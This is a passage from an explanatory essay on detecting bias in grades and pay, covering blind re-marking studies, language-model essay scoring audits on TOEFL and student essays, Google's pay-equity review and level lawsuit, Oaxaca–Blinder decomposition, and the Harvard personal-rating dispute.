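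Results from Swedish studies vary. Hinnerich and colleagues (2011) had a random sample of school essays re-marked blind and found a gender effect close to zero, according to Rangvid. Diamond and Persson (2016) found no bias by gender or immigrant status in high-stakes mathematics tests. But Sahlström and Silliman cite one Swedish study in which students with foreign backgrounds got lower marks from their teachers, and another in which teachers could be more generous to immigrants than to natives. The studies differ in subject, year and type of exam, so they don't contradict one another. But the variation makes it unsafe to correct marks in one school system by subtracting a bias measured in another.

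In *On the Origins of Gender-Biased Behavior*, Avitzour, Choen and colleagues (2020) brought the name-swapping method to Israel, where it rules out boys' conduct as an explanation for the result. They recruited 93 primary-school mathematics teachers, 88 of them women, and gave each the same 12 papers by real fifth-grade pupils. Every paper was labelled as a girl's for some teachers and as a boy's for others. Because Hebrew words can reveal the writer's gender, the researchers also edited the word endings in the pupils' answers. For each teacher, they calculated how far the marks and assessments departed from each paper's average, then compared the papers labelled as boys' with those labelled as girls'.

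In the experiment, teachers were more likely to favour boys if they associated boys with brilliance or science on tests designed to detect associations people may not be aware of. In Lavy's mathematics results, teachers' marks instead favoured girls, by 0.09 SD. The teachers in the experiment had never met the pupils, and they taught younger children. A stereotype about boys' talent may raise boys' marks and the experience of teaching boys may lower them, but neither study tests this.

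### A vague scale and a rubric

If bias depends on markers having discretion, more precise marking instructions should reduce it. *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Quinn, 2021) describes an online experiment, first published in 2020, that tested this in the United States. Teachers judged a short piece of writing attributed to an imaginary child. Its versions were identical except for subtle signals in the text that the child was Black or white.

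When Quinn asked whether the writing was at grade level, teachers were 4.7 percentage points more likely to say yes for the white child, according to The Hechinger Report. The difference disappeared when teachers had a rubric with specific criteria for how well the child had recounted an event. Education Week (2020) reported that about 37% of teachers said the writing met the criteria.

When teachers judge whether writing is at "grade level", they have to decide for themselves what a child of that age should manage, and they may decide differently for different children. The rubric removed that choice, but it also narrowed what teachers were judging. A teacher could believe that the white child was the better writer and still agree with everybody else about whether the text recounted an event. The experiment therefore shows that the bias can disappear from the record, but not that teachers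 using the rubric judged the two children's writing ability alike. In the terms used earlier, the rubric may have changed the target quality as well as the bias.

The Finnish results also suggest that rubrics have limits, since teachers had a detailed one and still marked the strongest immigrant students down. A rubric for a mathematics problem can settle almost every mark in advance, but a rubric for an essay has to use words like "clear" or "well argued", and someone has to decide whether they apply.

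Quinn doubts that current anti-bias training does much to change behaviour, and the experiment gives some support to that view. Almost half of the teachers took a test of implicit racial bias, and according to The Hechinger Report, neither their scores nor their stated attitudes were related to the gap in their grading. However, Avitzour and colleagues, using 108 separate judgements from each teacher, did find a link between implicit stereotypes and marking. At the least, an employer could not rely on an attitude test to pick unbiased markers.

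### Finding bias that is not there

The subtraction can also indicate bias when nobody is biased. Andersland points out that teachers who know a student may avoid giving a failing mark. If teachers compressed the whole scale, so that their mark was always 20 plus 0.7 times the blind mark, natives with a blind average of 58 would get 60.6 from their teachers, and immigrants with an average of 55 would get 58.5. The gap would shrink from 3 points to 2.1, which would look like a bias of 0.9 points in favour of immigrants, although the teachers applied the same formula to everyone. Putting both sets of marks on a common scale, as Lavy did, corrects for uniform compression but not for compression that affects only the weakest students. Andersland found signs that teachers' marks and blind marks relate differently to ability even when both come from the same test.

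Comparing students with the same blind mark can also make a fair teacher look biased. Rangvid mentions an estimate that the reliability of Danish essay marks is only 0.55, meaning that nearly half of the variation is noise. A student with a blind mark of 70 has therefore probably been lucky, and the best guess at the true quality lies between 70 and the average for the student's group. For natives with an average of 58, it is 0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 58, or 64.6. For immigrants with an average of 55, it is 63.25. A fair teacher will therefore give the immigrants 1.35 points less on average, which an analyst who trusts the blind mark will mistake for discrimination.

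Subtracting the overall gaps avoids this problem because good and bad luck balance out within each group. Researchers are still working on the problem, as in van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen's *Teacher bias or measurement error?*, last revised in September 2025. It could also affect the Finnish result about top students, because top students are defined by the censors' scores. But in its simple form the error would be about the same size at every grade, and Sahlström and Silliman found no gap at the three lowest passing grades.

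### How blind a blind mark is

The Finnish censors could not see the student's name, but they could see the teacher's score, which makes their marks a doubtful benchmark for measuring teachers' bias. Suppose a biased teacher takes 0.12 SD off an immigrant's answer, and the censor settles halfway between an independent judgement and the teacher's mark. The censor's mark then also falls, by 0.06 SD, which leaves a measured gap of only 0.06 SD. The true bias would be twice the published figure, and the other half would remain in the official grade. Nobody knows how much censors deferred, but they had some reason to, because a second censor has to confirm any departure of more than 25 points from the teacher's score.

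A marker who sees no name or score may still find clues to who the student is. Danish pupils typed their essays, so examiners could not recognise their handwriting, but in about 10% of the essays that Rangvid inspected, pupils had written their own names somewhere, for example in the byline of an invented newspaper article. Pupils also tended to choose narrators of their own gender. Rangvid suggests that examiners could choose the narrator themselves by asking everyone to tell the story as Peter. Lavy acknowledges that state examiners in Israel could often recognise a girl's handwriting, and that Hebrew verbs show the writer's gender. But the estimates were similar in subjects where students mostly wrote numbers or ticked boxes.

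Clues like these let some of the bias into blind marking, so comparing blind marks with named ones underestimates it. A language model that scores essays without names has access to the same clues in the wording.

A rubric can penalise a group even if the marker doesn't know who belongs to it. In the example at the start, natives were still 3 points ahead after blind marking. Suppose the rubric gives 10 of the 100 marks for grammar, and students writing in their second language lose 3 more of those marks on average. That would explain the whole remaining gap. Grammar is part of what a language exam is meant to test, but in a history exam it may have little to do with knowing history, and the grade then has a construct gap that comes from choosing what to record. Blind marking can't fix this, because blind markers use the same rubric. Developers who pay for blind re-rating of old labels also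 get the old criteria applied again, unless they change them.

Hiding the name also removes information. A teacher may recognise a clumsy sentence as an attempt at an idea the student explained well in class. The teacher should ignore this if the mark is meant to describe only the answers on the page. But if the mark is meant to describe what the student learned in a year, the teacher knows more than any outside marker, and some of the difference between their marks may be the outsider's mistake. Israeli schools may adjust the school mark for earlier performance, so the two marks Lavy compared may not have had quite the same purpose.

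Blind marking also comes too late to affect how students were taught. Sahlström and Silliman found that, among earlier groups of students from the same Finnish schools, the schools where teachers marked immigrants down were also worse at getting immigrants into higher education, relative to their record with natives. They compared immigrants at the most biased quarter of schools with those at a typical school, and put the drop in enrolment at 16% in their introduction and 27% in their results. This is a correlation between schools (p = 0.027), and the teachers' exam marks had no bearing on admission, so the marks themselves cannot have caused the drop. They may reflect how those teachers treated immigrants in class.

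A student discouraged by a teacher may learn less, and a blind marker will then accurately give that student a lower mark. Other students never apply for the courses that lead to the exam. Sahlström and Silliman simulated admission to Finland's academic upper-secondary schools, raising immigrants' earlier grades to cancel a bias of the size they had measured. This barely narrowed the gap in admissions, because most of the gap came from where the students had chosen to apply.

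## English essays scored by a language model

A language model that scores essays without names is, in a sense, marking blind, but the wording can still reveal a writer's first language. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested how one such model scored people writing in a foreign language. Their essays came from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which the American testing organisation ETS runs and many universities use in admissions.

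Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3, a model that anyone can download from Google, by training it further on 480 examples of one task. Each example contained the TOEFL scoring guide, one of two essay questions, a test-taker's answer and the score from human raters. The model learned to respond with only a number from 0 to 5, in half-point steps.

The test set was much larger, with 12,100 essays from 2006 and 2007, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. None of its eight questions had appeared in the fine-tuning. At least two trained raters scored every essay. ETS combined their scores but released only a band for each essay: low for scores of 1.0 to 2.0, medium for 2.5 to 3.5 and high for 4.0 to 5.0. Gayed sorted the model's scores into the same bands.

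### A good agreement rate and a steady gap

The model and the raters chose the same band for 77.8% of the essays, whereas calling every essay medium would have matched the raters 54.3% of the time. Only two essays were placed two bands away from the raters' choice. The agreement rate varied little by first language, from 75.6% for Italian speakers to 79.8% for Turkish speakers. If anything, the model did slightly better on East Asian writers, with agreement rates averaging 78.9% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers and 76.4% for French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers.

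In the half-point scores, however, essays by the European group scored higher than essays by the East Asian group that the raters had put in the same band. The gap was 0.21 points for low essays, 0.33 for medium ones and 0.30 for high ones. The 11 languages also ranked in nearly the same order in every band, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.96, so the differences were systematic rather than random.

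An overall agreement rate can fail to show a consistent shift in a model's scores. If the model scores one group low, it agrees with raters more often about that group's weak essays and less often about its strong ones, and the two effects can cancel out.

| Raters' band | What the model did | European group | East Asian group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Kept it low | 48.3% | 66.0% |
| Low | Moved it up | 51.7% | 34.0% |
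| High | Moved it down | 20.9% | 44.0% |

The low-band figures come from 321 European and 500 East Asian essays, and the high-band figures combine Gayed's results for the separate languages. If a university course required at least a medium score, using the model's scores would admit about half of the European writers whom the raters' scores would have excluded, but only a third of the East Asian ones.

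A lack of examples in the fine-tuning data cannot explain the low scores of Chinese, Korean and Japanese speakers, whose languages were among the four best represented. The mix of languages was very uneven, with 83 of the 480 essays written by Chinese speakers and only 5 by Italian speakers. But Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost equal numbers, 56 and 52, and the model shifted Korean speakers' scores down and Spanish speakers' scores up. Across all 11 languages, the correlation between the number of essays and the shift was −0.43, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few languages.

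This rules out the number of essays per language as the cause, but not the essays' scores. If the raters of the 480 essays were harsher on Korean speakers than the raters of the 12,100 were, the model could have learned that harshness from the 56 Korean examples. The check also doesn't cover the vast amount of text that Google had already trained Gemma on.

### Accurate or biased, with the same gap

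Two explanations remain for Gayed's results, and both may be partly true. The bands are coarse, so European writers' medium essays may really be better than East Asian writers', and the model's scores may reflect that. Or the model may respond to sentence structures and typical errors linked to a first language in ways the scoring guide does not justify.

Two invented sets of six essays show why the published data cannot settle the matter. In the first set, the model is accurate, in that each of its scores equals the raters' exact score.

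| Essay | Raters' exact score (unpublished) | Published band | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European 1 | 3.0 | Medium | 3.0 |
| European 2 | 3.5 | Medium | 3.5 |
| European 3 | 3.5 | Medium | 3.5 |
| East Asian 1 | 2.5 | Medium | 2.5 |
| East Asian 2 | 3.0 | Medium | 3.0 |
| East Asian 3 | 3.5 | Medium | 3.5 |

In the other set, the raters judged the two groups equally good, and the model took half a point off two of the East Asian essays.

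| Essay | Raters' exact score (unpublished) | Published band | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European 1 | 3.0 | Medium | 3.0 |
| European 2 | 3.5 | Medium | 3.5 |
| European 3 | 3.5 | Medium | 3.5 |
| East Asian 1 | 3.0 | Medium | 2.5 |
| East Asian 2 | 3.5 | Medium | 3.0 |
| East Asian 3 | 3.5 | Medium | 3.5 |

An outside researcher can see only the last two columns, which are identical in both tables. Either way, the model's scores average 3.33 for the European essays and 3.00 for the East Asian ones, a gap of 0.33.

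Gayed names two kinds of data that would help: the exact scores that ETS holds, or an independent second rating of a sample of the essays. The exact scores would be enough to tell these two tables apart. With real ratings, though, the second rating would be the better test, for the same reason that a fair teacher in Denmark could look biased next to a noisy blind mark. The raters put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of Japanese speakers'. A German speaker's essay in the medium band is therefore more likely than a Japanese speaker's to be a strong essay that the raters underrated by chance. An accurate model would score that essay above the raters' exact score and so look biased. Fresh ratings by other people would not repeat the first raters' chance errors, so the model's gap could fairly be compared with the gap in those ratings.

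Gayed's tables already contain a hint. Across the 11 languages, the model's shift has a correlation of 0.94 with the share of essays that the raters put in the high band. Hindi speakers, who belong to neither group but did very well with the raters, got a larger upward shift than Spanish speakers, and Italian speakers got almost none. So the shift follows how strong a group is more closely than it follows geography, as one would expect if the differences inside the bands were real. (A model that gave too much weight to fluent grammar could produce a similar pattern, if the stronger groups also have the better grammar.)

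A rough calculation suggests that real differences explain only part of the 0.33-point gap. If the exact scores for each language follow a bell curve that fits the published band shares, the raters' own scores inside the medium band would differ by only about 0.1 points between the European and East Asian groups. If 30% of the variation in ratings within each language were also noise, an accurate model would show a gap of about 0.2 points, leaving more than a third of the 0.33 unexplained. Both the bell curve and the 30% are assumptions.

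Gayed also cites an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), who fine-tuned a different model, GPT-3.5, and found that it overrated German speakers more than the three other groups they examined. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Gemma. But the earlier study doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because German speakers were also the strongest group.

### Human scores as the standard

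The model's two largest errors were on essays by French speakers, which the raters had called low and the model had scored 4.0 and 4.5. Gayed read them and found clear, well-organised arguments that broke off in mid-sentence. Perhaps the raters had marked them down for being unfinished, or had seen something that the public files leave out, or had been wrong. Both scores count as mistakes by the model when the agreement rate is calculated.

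Most research on automated marking measures a model against human scores. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, call the combined human score the "ground truth" and define bias as the average of the model's score minus the human one. Comparing this difference between two groups is the same method researchers use to compare teachers with blind markers. Because the human scores are the baseline, any bias in them distorts the result.

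If markers take 3 points off every essay by a member of one group, a model that copies them has a measured bias of zero and counts as fair. A model that scores every essay correctly has a measured bias of 3 points in that group's favour, and a developer might well lower the group's scores to remove it.

Kucia and colleagues recommend a correction of this kind. They found that models scored grammar and other mechanical aspects of writing more harshly than people did, and they suggest estimating the difference from a small set of human-scored essays and adjusting for it. This is reasonable if the aim is to make a model's scores interchangeable with the markers'. A single adjustment for everyone would leave the gap between groups unchanged, but a developer who calculated a separate adjustment for each group would write the markers' bias into the model. Gayed is more cautious and says researchers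 must first find out whether the TOEFL gap reflects bias or a real difference in proficiency.

Automated scores have been both lower and higher than human scores for similar groups of students. The Hechinger Report described a 2024 analysis in which two ETS researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 13,121 American school essays on a scale of 1 to 6. It scored white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than human raters did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower. An older ETS program, e-rater, scored TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than people did. One suggested reason is that some test-takers had memorised well-structured paragraphs, and human raters noticed that these were off-topic. In that case the human raters were probably right, so it would be a mistake to dismiss human scores altogether as a standard.

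The GPT-4o result may partly reflect a tendency to avoid extreme scores. The model gave three perfect scores, compared with 732 from the human raters, and Asian Americans had the highest human average, 4.3 against 3.7 overall. A model that shrank every distance from the average by a third would take an extra 0.2 points off any group that was 0.6 above average, whoever was in it.

More recent models also give marks too close to the middle. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low. Combining their marks did not remove the error because all three models shared it, just as adding human markers does not remove a bias they have in common. According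 to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the models matched the human degree class for 63% of the Cambridge essays but only 35% of those from Manchester Metropolitan.

Corsi and colleagues also found that the models gave more credit than people did for longer essays, wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. The university's account calls the models "oversensitive" to these features. This description assumes that the human weighting is correct, which is plausible for a psychology essay, but agreement figures alone can't establish it.

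Human marks aren't very consistent either. Corsi and colleagues cite a study of British psychology degrees in which two people marked the same work. The correlation between their marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, depending on the compulsory unit. At the lower end, a second human marker would look like a poor substitute for the first. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covers a study of 50 bioscience essays in which one ChatGPT mark differed from the human mark by 40 points out of 100. The researchers add that close alignment may be hard to achieve because human markers vary.

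### Changing only the style or the label

Researchers can avoid relying on human scores by running an audit experiment, which compares a model's scores only with each other.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether writing style affects the scores that language models give. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three more versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides") and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two models from 2024 scored every version out of 10. The models were explicitly told to judge the content and ignore grammar, style and non-standard English, but they still gave the rewritten essays lower scores.

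| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Programming answers and most mathematics answers lost almost no points, although Qwen took 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. The models gave nearly all the mathematics answers close to full marks, which left little room for differences to appear.

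The instructions told the model to ignore phrasing, so taking off 1.35 points for it was an error, whatever a human marker would have done. The weak point is the claim that the content stayed the same. That is easy to check in algebra, but turning a formal argument into slang may also make it vaguer, and some of the penalty may be for that.

The experiment measures how much a style of writing lowers an essay's score, and the effect on a group depends on what share of its members write that way. If half the essays in one group and a tenth in another had the non-native phrasing, Llama's penalty would lower the first group's average by 0.54 points more than the second's. Those shares are hypothetical, and real students' phrasing may be milder than the phrasing in the researchers' versions.

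These results make bias a more credible explanation for Gayed's gap, since they show that models can respond to non-native phrasing even when told not to. They can't confirm it, because TOEFL is a language test and its raters are supposed to consider phrasing. A more direct test would give a model two versions of the same essay, one with errors typical of Korean speakers and the other with errors typical of Spanish speakers. That test would still depend on human judgement, because somebody would have to decide which errors were equally serious.

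The effect of a racial label is easier to isolate than the effect of writing style. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) gave ChatGPT the same third-grade essay twice, changing only the word for the pupil's race in the prompt. The essay got 1 out of 2 when the pupil was labelled "White" and 0 when the pupil was labelled "Black". Hardy presents this single pair as an illustration. Chatbots can score the same text differently from one attempt to the next, so only many repetitions could show how often the label makes a difference.

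Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, changing only the names on otherwise identical applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. They also added artificial biases to the triage data to test what their method could detect. It reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so it could also have missed small real biases.

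When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models tied them every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models nearly always identified it as a test of fairness. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just reflect identical content. Either way, such an obvious comparison reveals little about how a model treats ordinary applicants, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on rankings in which the applications also differed in quality.

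They describe names as a thin signal and warn that their results may not carry over to race or gender conveyed through dialect. Essays contain much more than a name, and *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), which examines automated feedback on writing, cites evidence that language models can infer students' identities from their essays. Gayed's model never received a name, so swapping names could not have revealed the gap between its scores for Korean and German speakers.

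## Job levels in Google's pay review and personal ratings at Harvard

Employers and economists look for bias in pay by comparing people who are alike in whatever should determine it, such as job, experience or performance. Statisticians call this adjusting for a variable. But some of these variables also record somebody's decision about the employee, and the comparison does not test that decision for bias.

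Google's review of its pay for 2018 had this difficulty. *Ensuring we pay fairly and equitably* explains that the company models each employee's pay from the market rate for the job, the location, the job level and a performance rating. Managers can adjust the result if they give a clear reason. Every year the company compares employees who share a job, level, location and rating. If it finds a statistically significant pay difference by gender or race, it raises pay in that group until the difference is gone.

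Google's 2018 pay review covered 91% of employees and led to increases of $9.7 million for 10,677 people, or about $900 each. The year before, the company had paid about $270,000 to 228 people, according to *At Google, a Rarity* (Shoot, 2019). Google gave two reasons for the jump. It had looked for discrepancies in its offers to new employees, which accounted for 49% of the money, and the analysis showed men as underpaid in one very large group, Level 4 software engineers, because managers had given women more discretionary money.

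A review of this kind can find only some biases. Google's formula already gives the same modelled pay to people with the same job, location, level and rating, so comparing those people mainly reveals what managers and recruiters did outside the formula. Both 2018 discrepancies were of this type. If Google had hired a woman one level too low, her modelled pay would have been correct for that level, and comparing her with others at the same level would have shown no discrepancy.

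### The lawsuit over job levels

Women who had worked at Google were already making this complaint in court. Three sued in 2017, and a fourth joined later. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ellis v. Google* summarises their claim that the company put women in job levels and career ladders with lower pay ceilings than those of men with similar experience, and kept them there. One plaintiff said that Google had placed her at Level 3, the level for new graduates, although she had four years of experience. Soon afterwards a man with similar experience started at Level 4, Fortune (2022) reports. The plaintiffs argued that Google chose levels partly from what people had earned in their last job. If the plaintiffs were right, an old wage could influence an employee's level at Google, much as Aileen Rizo's old wage determined her step on the salary schedule in Fresno. The level would then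 appear in the pay review as a neutral fact about the job.

The women's lawyer, James Finberg, called it "very disappointing" that Google had responded by raising the pay of 8,000 male engineers, according to MPR News' *Google pay study finds it underpaid men for some jobs*. Google never published the number of men. Finberg said the review contradicted an expert analysis of the company's own payroll data. Joelle Emerson, who runs the consulting company Paradigm, thought Google should examine the structural problems that women engineers faced.

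Google had acknowledged in its own announcement that equal pay within a level was "only part of the story", because levels, performance ratings and promotions also affect pay. It promised to review all three, starting with the levels it gave to new employees. Google's later *Our annual pay equity review* reported pay increases totalling $5.1 million for 2% of employees and again named level, ratings and promotion history as influences on pay.

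A California judge certified the lawsuit as a class action in May 2021. In June 2022 Google agreed to pay $118 million to about 15,500 women in 236 job titles, according to Lieff Cabraser (2022), one of the firms that represented them. That is roughly $7,600 per woman before legal fees. The settlement also required an outside expert to analyse how Google assigned levels at hiring, an independent labour economist to review its pay equity studies, and a monitor to supervise the work for three years. The judge gave final approval that October.

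The settlement does not establish that the levels were biased. The Quint's *Google's Unequal Pay to Women* quotes a statement in which Google said it still believed strongly in the equity of its policies. The complaint also alleged that a federal review in 2015 had found a pay gap between men and women of six to seven standard deviations. That figure measures how unlikely a gap is to arise by chance, not its size in dollars, and a modest gap can reach it in a company with many thousands of employees. It also does not show which variables the federal reviewers should have adjusted for.

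### Splitting a pay gap into two parts

Economists have a standard method for separating the two complaints, called Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder. It divides the gap between two groups' average pay into a part due to differences in characteristics, such as job level, and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics. The numbers below are invented to resemble the situation Google's critics described.

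| | Share of men | Men's pay | Share of women | Women's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 40% | $120,000 | 70% | $122,000 |
| Level 4 | 60% | $160,000 | 30% | $162,000 |
| Average | | $144,000 | | $134,000 |

Women earn $2,000 more than men at each level, yet on average they earn $10,000 less, because most of them are at Level 3. If the women kept their levels but received men's pay, they would average $132,000 (70% of $120,000 plus 30% of $160,000). The men's average is $12,000 above this figure, and that difference is due to level. The women's actual average is $2,000 above it, so the part due to pay within levels is minus $2,000, which brings the total gap to $10,000.

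With many characteristics instead of one, economists fit an equation for men's pay and another for women's. If *X* stands for a group's average characteristics and *β* for the pay attached to each of them, then

**gap = (X_men − X_women) × β_men + X_women × (β_men − β_women)**

The first term is the "explained" part and the second the "unexplained" part. The split can depend on whether men's or women's pay rates are used to value the difference in levels. In the table the choice makes no difference, because moving up a level adds $40,000 to pay for both sexes. But if women at Level 4 earned $152,000, the gap would be $13,000, and level would explain $12,000 of it at men's rates or $9,000 at women's rates.

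The economist Sharmila Choudhury observed in 1993 that economists traditionally called the unexplained part discrimination, but that it might simply reflect something missing from the equation. The explained part may contain discrimination too, so neither part measures it. Men in the invented payroll earn $2,000 less than women in the same position, so the payroll is biased against men if Google's levels are fair. But if the levels are wrong and men and women are equally qualified, it is biased against women by $10,000 on average.

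A few mistakes in assigning levels can reverse the review's result. Each woman who belongs at Level 4 but is placed at Level 3 loses $40,000, which lowers the average for a group of 100 women by $400. Five such women cancel the $2,000 advantage that women have within levels. If 6 or more of every 100 women are a level too low, women as a group are underpaid, even though the review finds that men are.

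In this example, Google's remedy would give every man $2,000 more. That would make pay equal within each level, but it would also raise the men's average to $146,000 and widen the raw gap from $10,000 to $12,000.

The women's higher average pay within levels could even result from placing some women at too low a level. Suppose that 30 of the 70 women at Level 3 belong at Level 4, and that their managers recognise their ability and pay each of them an extra $4,667. The other 40 earn the same $120,000 as the men. The women at Level 3 then average $122,000, as in the table, and a review would flag the men as underpaid, although each of those 30 women earns about $35,000 less than a man at Level 4. Similarly, the women admitted to the imaginary medical school had better marks because they had faced a higher bar. Google's result for its Level 4 engineers fits this explanation about as well as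 it fits managers favouring women. Comparing people with the same performance rating should remove some of this effect, provided the ratings are fair.

Leaving level out of the analysis would also be risky. A new graduate and an engineer with four years of experience may do quite different work, and an analyst who ignored this would count the whole difference in their pay as bias. The analyst needs evidence about how people got their levels, such as the experience and education on their applications. This is presumably why the settlement provided for an expert on levelling as well as an economist.

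### Raw and adjusted gaps in national figures

National pay statistics involve the same choice. The raw gap compares all employed men with all employed women, or only those who work full time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings were $1,204 in 2025* (2026) reports that the median American woman working full time earned $1,089 a week in 2025, 82.1% of the median man's $1,326. USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?* (2026) gives figures of $1,135 for women and $1,359 for men in the third quarter of 2026, a ratio of about 84%.

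Most of the pay gap between women and men remains when they are compared within the same occupation. IWPR's *The Numbers Don’t Add Up* (2026), a fact sheet from an American research institute, finds that women earned less than men in all 20 of the occupations that employ the most women and in all 20 that employ the most men. In nearly two-thirds of occupations, women earned between 70% and 90% of what men did. But an occupation such as software development includes people at many levels, so these figures can't distinguish lower pay for women at the same level from women holding lower-level jobs.

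An adjusted pay gap allows for several characteristics at once. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) cites an American estimate by Blau and Kahn (2017), in which a raw gap of about 20% fell to about 9% after adjustment for a range of worker and job characteristics. Germany's statistics office, Destatis, publishes a more recent estimate. In 2025 German men earned €27.05 an hour on average and women €4.24 less, a raw gap of 16%. The figures in the breakdown below come from osna.fm's *German Gender Pay Gap Remains Stubbornly High*, except the fourth row, which is calculated as the remainder.

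| Source of the German gap | Euros per hour | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| More women in part-time work | 0.81 | 19% |
| Occupation and industry | 0.75 | 18% |
| Skill level that the job requires | 0.55 | 13% |
| Other measured differences | 0.42 | 10% |
| Unexplained | 1.71 | 40% |

The unexplained €1.71 is the adjusted gap, about 6% of men's pay. According to The Star's *Women are being paid less than men in Germany* (2026), the statistics office considers this an upper limit for pay discrimination by employers because its data lack detail on career breaks, which probably explain some of the difference.

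This reasoning is sound for unequal pay in comparable jobs, but it doesn't cover employers who put women in less demanding jobs than they are qualified for. If the whole amount in the third row, Germany's counterpart to Google's levels, came from such decisions, the gap due to employers could be as high as €2.26, or 8.4% of men's pay. So the 6% may be too high because a legitimate factor is missing, but it may also be too low because the adjustment includes a factor that itself reflects discrimination. Working out the right number would require information that payroll data don't contain about which jobs women would hold without discrimination.

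### Harvard's personal rating

Two economists had the same argument in court about admissions to Harvard. Students for Fair Admissions sued the university in 2014 for discriminating against Asian Americans. Experts for both sides received the records of more than 150,000 domestic applicants, covering six years.

Harvard's admissions officers rated each applicant on academic work, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities, with 1 as the best score. The personal rating was meant to capture traits such as likeability, courage and kindness. Arcidiacono and colleagues consider it the vaguest of the four. Harvard instructed officers to give a 2 for "very strong" personal qualities and a 3 for "generally positive" ones.

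Most applicants did not belong to the groups that get large preferences, such as recruited athletes and the children of alumni, donors or staff. Among this majority, Harvard admitted 5.13% of Asian Americans and 4.89% of white applicants, so the raw figures show no disadvantage for Asian Americans. But the Asian Americans had much stronger academic records. The top tenth by grades and test scores included 7,225 Asian Americans and only 4,963 white applicants, although there were 42% more white applicants overall. Adjustment usually shrinks a pay gap, but adjusting for academic record here makes a gap appear. Within that top tenth, Harvard admitted 12.7% of the Asian Americans and 15.3% of the white applicants.

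The personal rating could explain some of it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) found that in the top academic tenth, 22.2% of Asian Americans received a 1 or 2 for personal qualities, compared with 29.6% of white applicants, 34.2% of Hispanic applicants and 47% of African Americans. The experts' central dispute was whether to adjust for this rating. David Card, for Harvard, included it and found no statistically significant effect of being Asian American, while Peter Arcidiacono, for the plaintiffs, left it out and found a penalty.

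A simplified example shows how both could be competent and still disagree. Take applicants with equally good academic records, and suppose that 30% of the white applicants and 22% of the Asian Americans have a high personal rating. Harvard admits 30% of those with a high rating and 5% of the rest, whatever their race. (The admission rates are invented.)

| | White applicants | Asian Americans |
|---|---|---|
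| High rating | 30% | 22% |
| Admitted, of those with a high rating | 30% | 30% |
| Admitted, of the rest | 5% | 5% |
| Admitted overall | 12.5% | 10.5% |

The gap is 2 percentage points, but it disappears after adjusting for the rating. The table would be the same whether white applicants had shown more leadership and kindness in their essays and references, or the two groups were equally impressive and the readers marked Asian Americans down. In the first case, leaving out the rating would suggest a bias that doesn't exist, while in the second, adjusting for it would hide a real one.

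### The case for including the rating

Card (2018), in *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D*, uses an example about pay to explain the danger of leaving out a variable. In the example, young employees suspect their employer of underpaying them, and the company pays for education and experience. If an analysis includes age and education but omits experience, a pay difference caused by experience will appear to be caused by age. Card argued that the personal rating was Harvard's best available record of qualities it openly valued, and that Arcidiacono had modelled what he thought Harvard should value instead of what it did value.

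Arcidiacono had evidence that the personal rating itself was biased. In his statistical model of the rating, Asian Americans still received lower ratings after he adjusted for nearly everything in the database. In his preferred version, the average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a 1 or 2, compared with 21.6% if race had no effect. Card replied that the database left out much of what the readers saw. It had no assessment of the personal essay, and it reduced each teacher's letter to a single number that mixed academic and personal praise.

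Card also pointed to an inconsistency in Arcidiacono's reasoning. Similar models of the academic and extracurricular ratings showed an unexplained advantage for Asian Americans. Arcidiacono attributed that advantage to strengths the data didn't capture, but he attributed the unexplained disadvantage in the personal rating to bias. Card thought that if missing information could explain the advantage, it could also explain the disadvantage.

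When Arcidiacono added information about neighbourhoods, schools, references and alumni interviews to the model of the personal rating, the estimated penalty shrank by almost 30%. Card also argued that adding the missing information, which was of a similar, non-academic kind, might have shrunk the penalty further.

### The case for leaving it out

Arcidiacono and colleagues, two of whom had worked for the plaintiffs, reply that the pattern in the personal rating doesn't look like the result of missing information. Asian Americans were stronger than white applicants on the recorded characteristics that go with a high personal rating, and groups that are stronger on recorded characteristics tend to be stronger on unrecorded ones too. The researchers use the same argument to answer the charge of inconsistency. If a group with strong records is rated even higher than those records predict, unrecorded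 strengths are a natural explanation, but they don't easily explain a lower rating than predicted.

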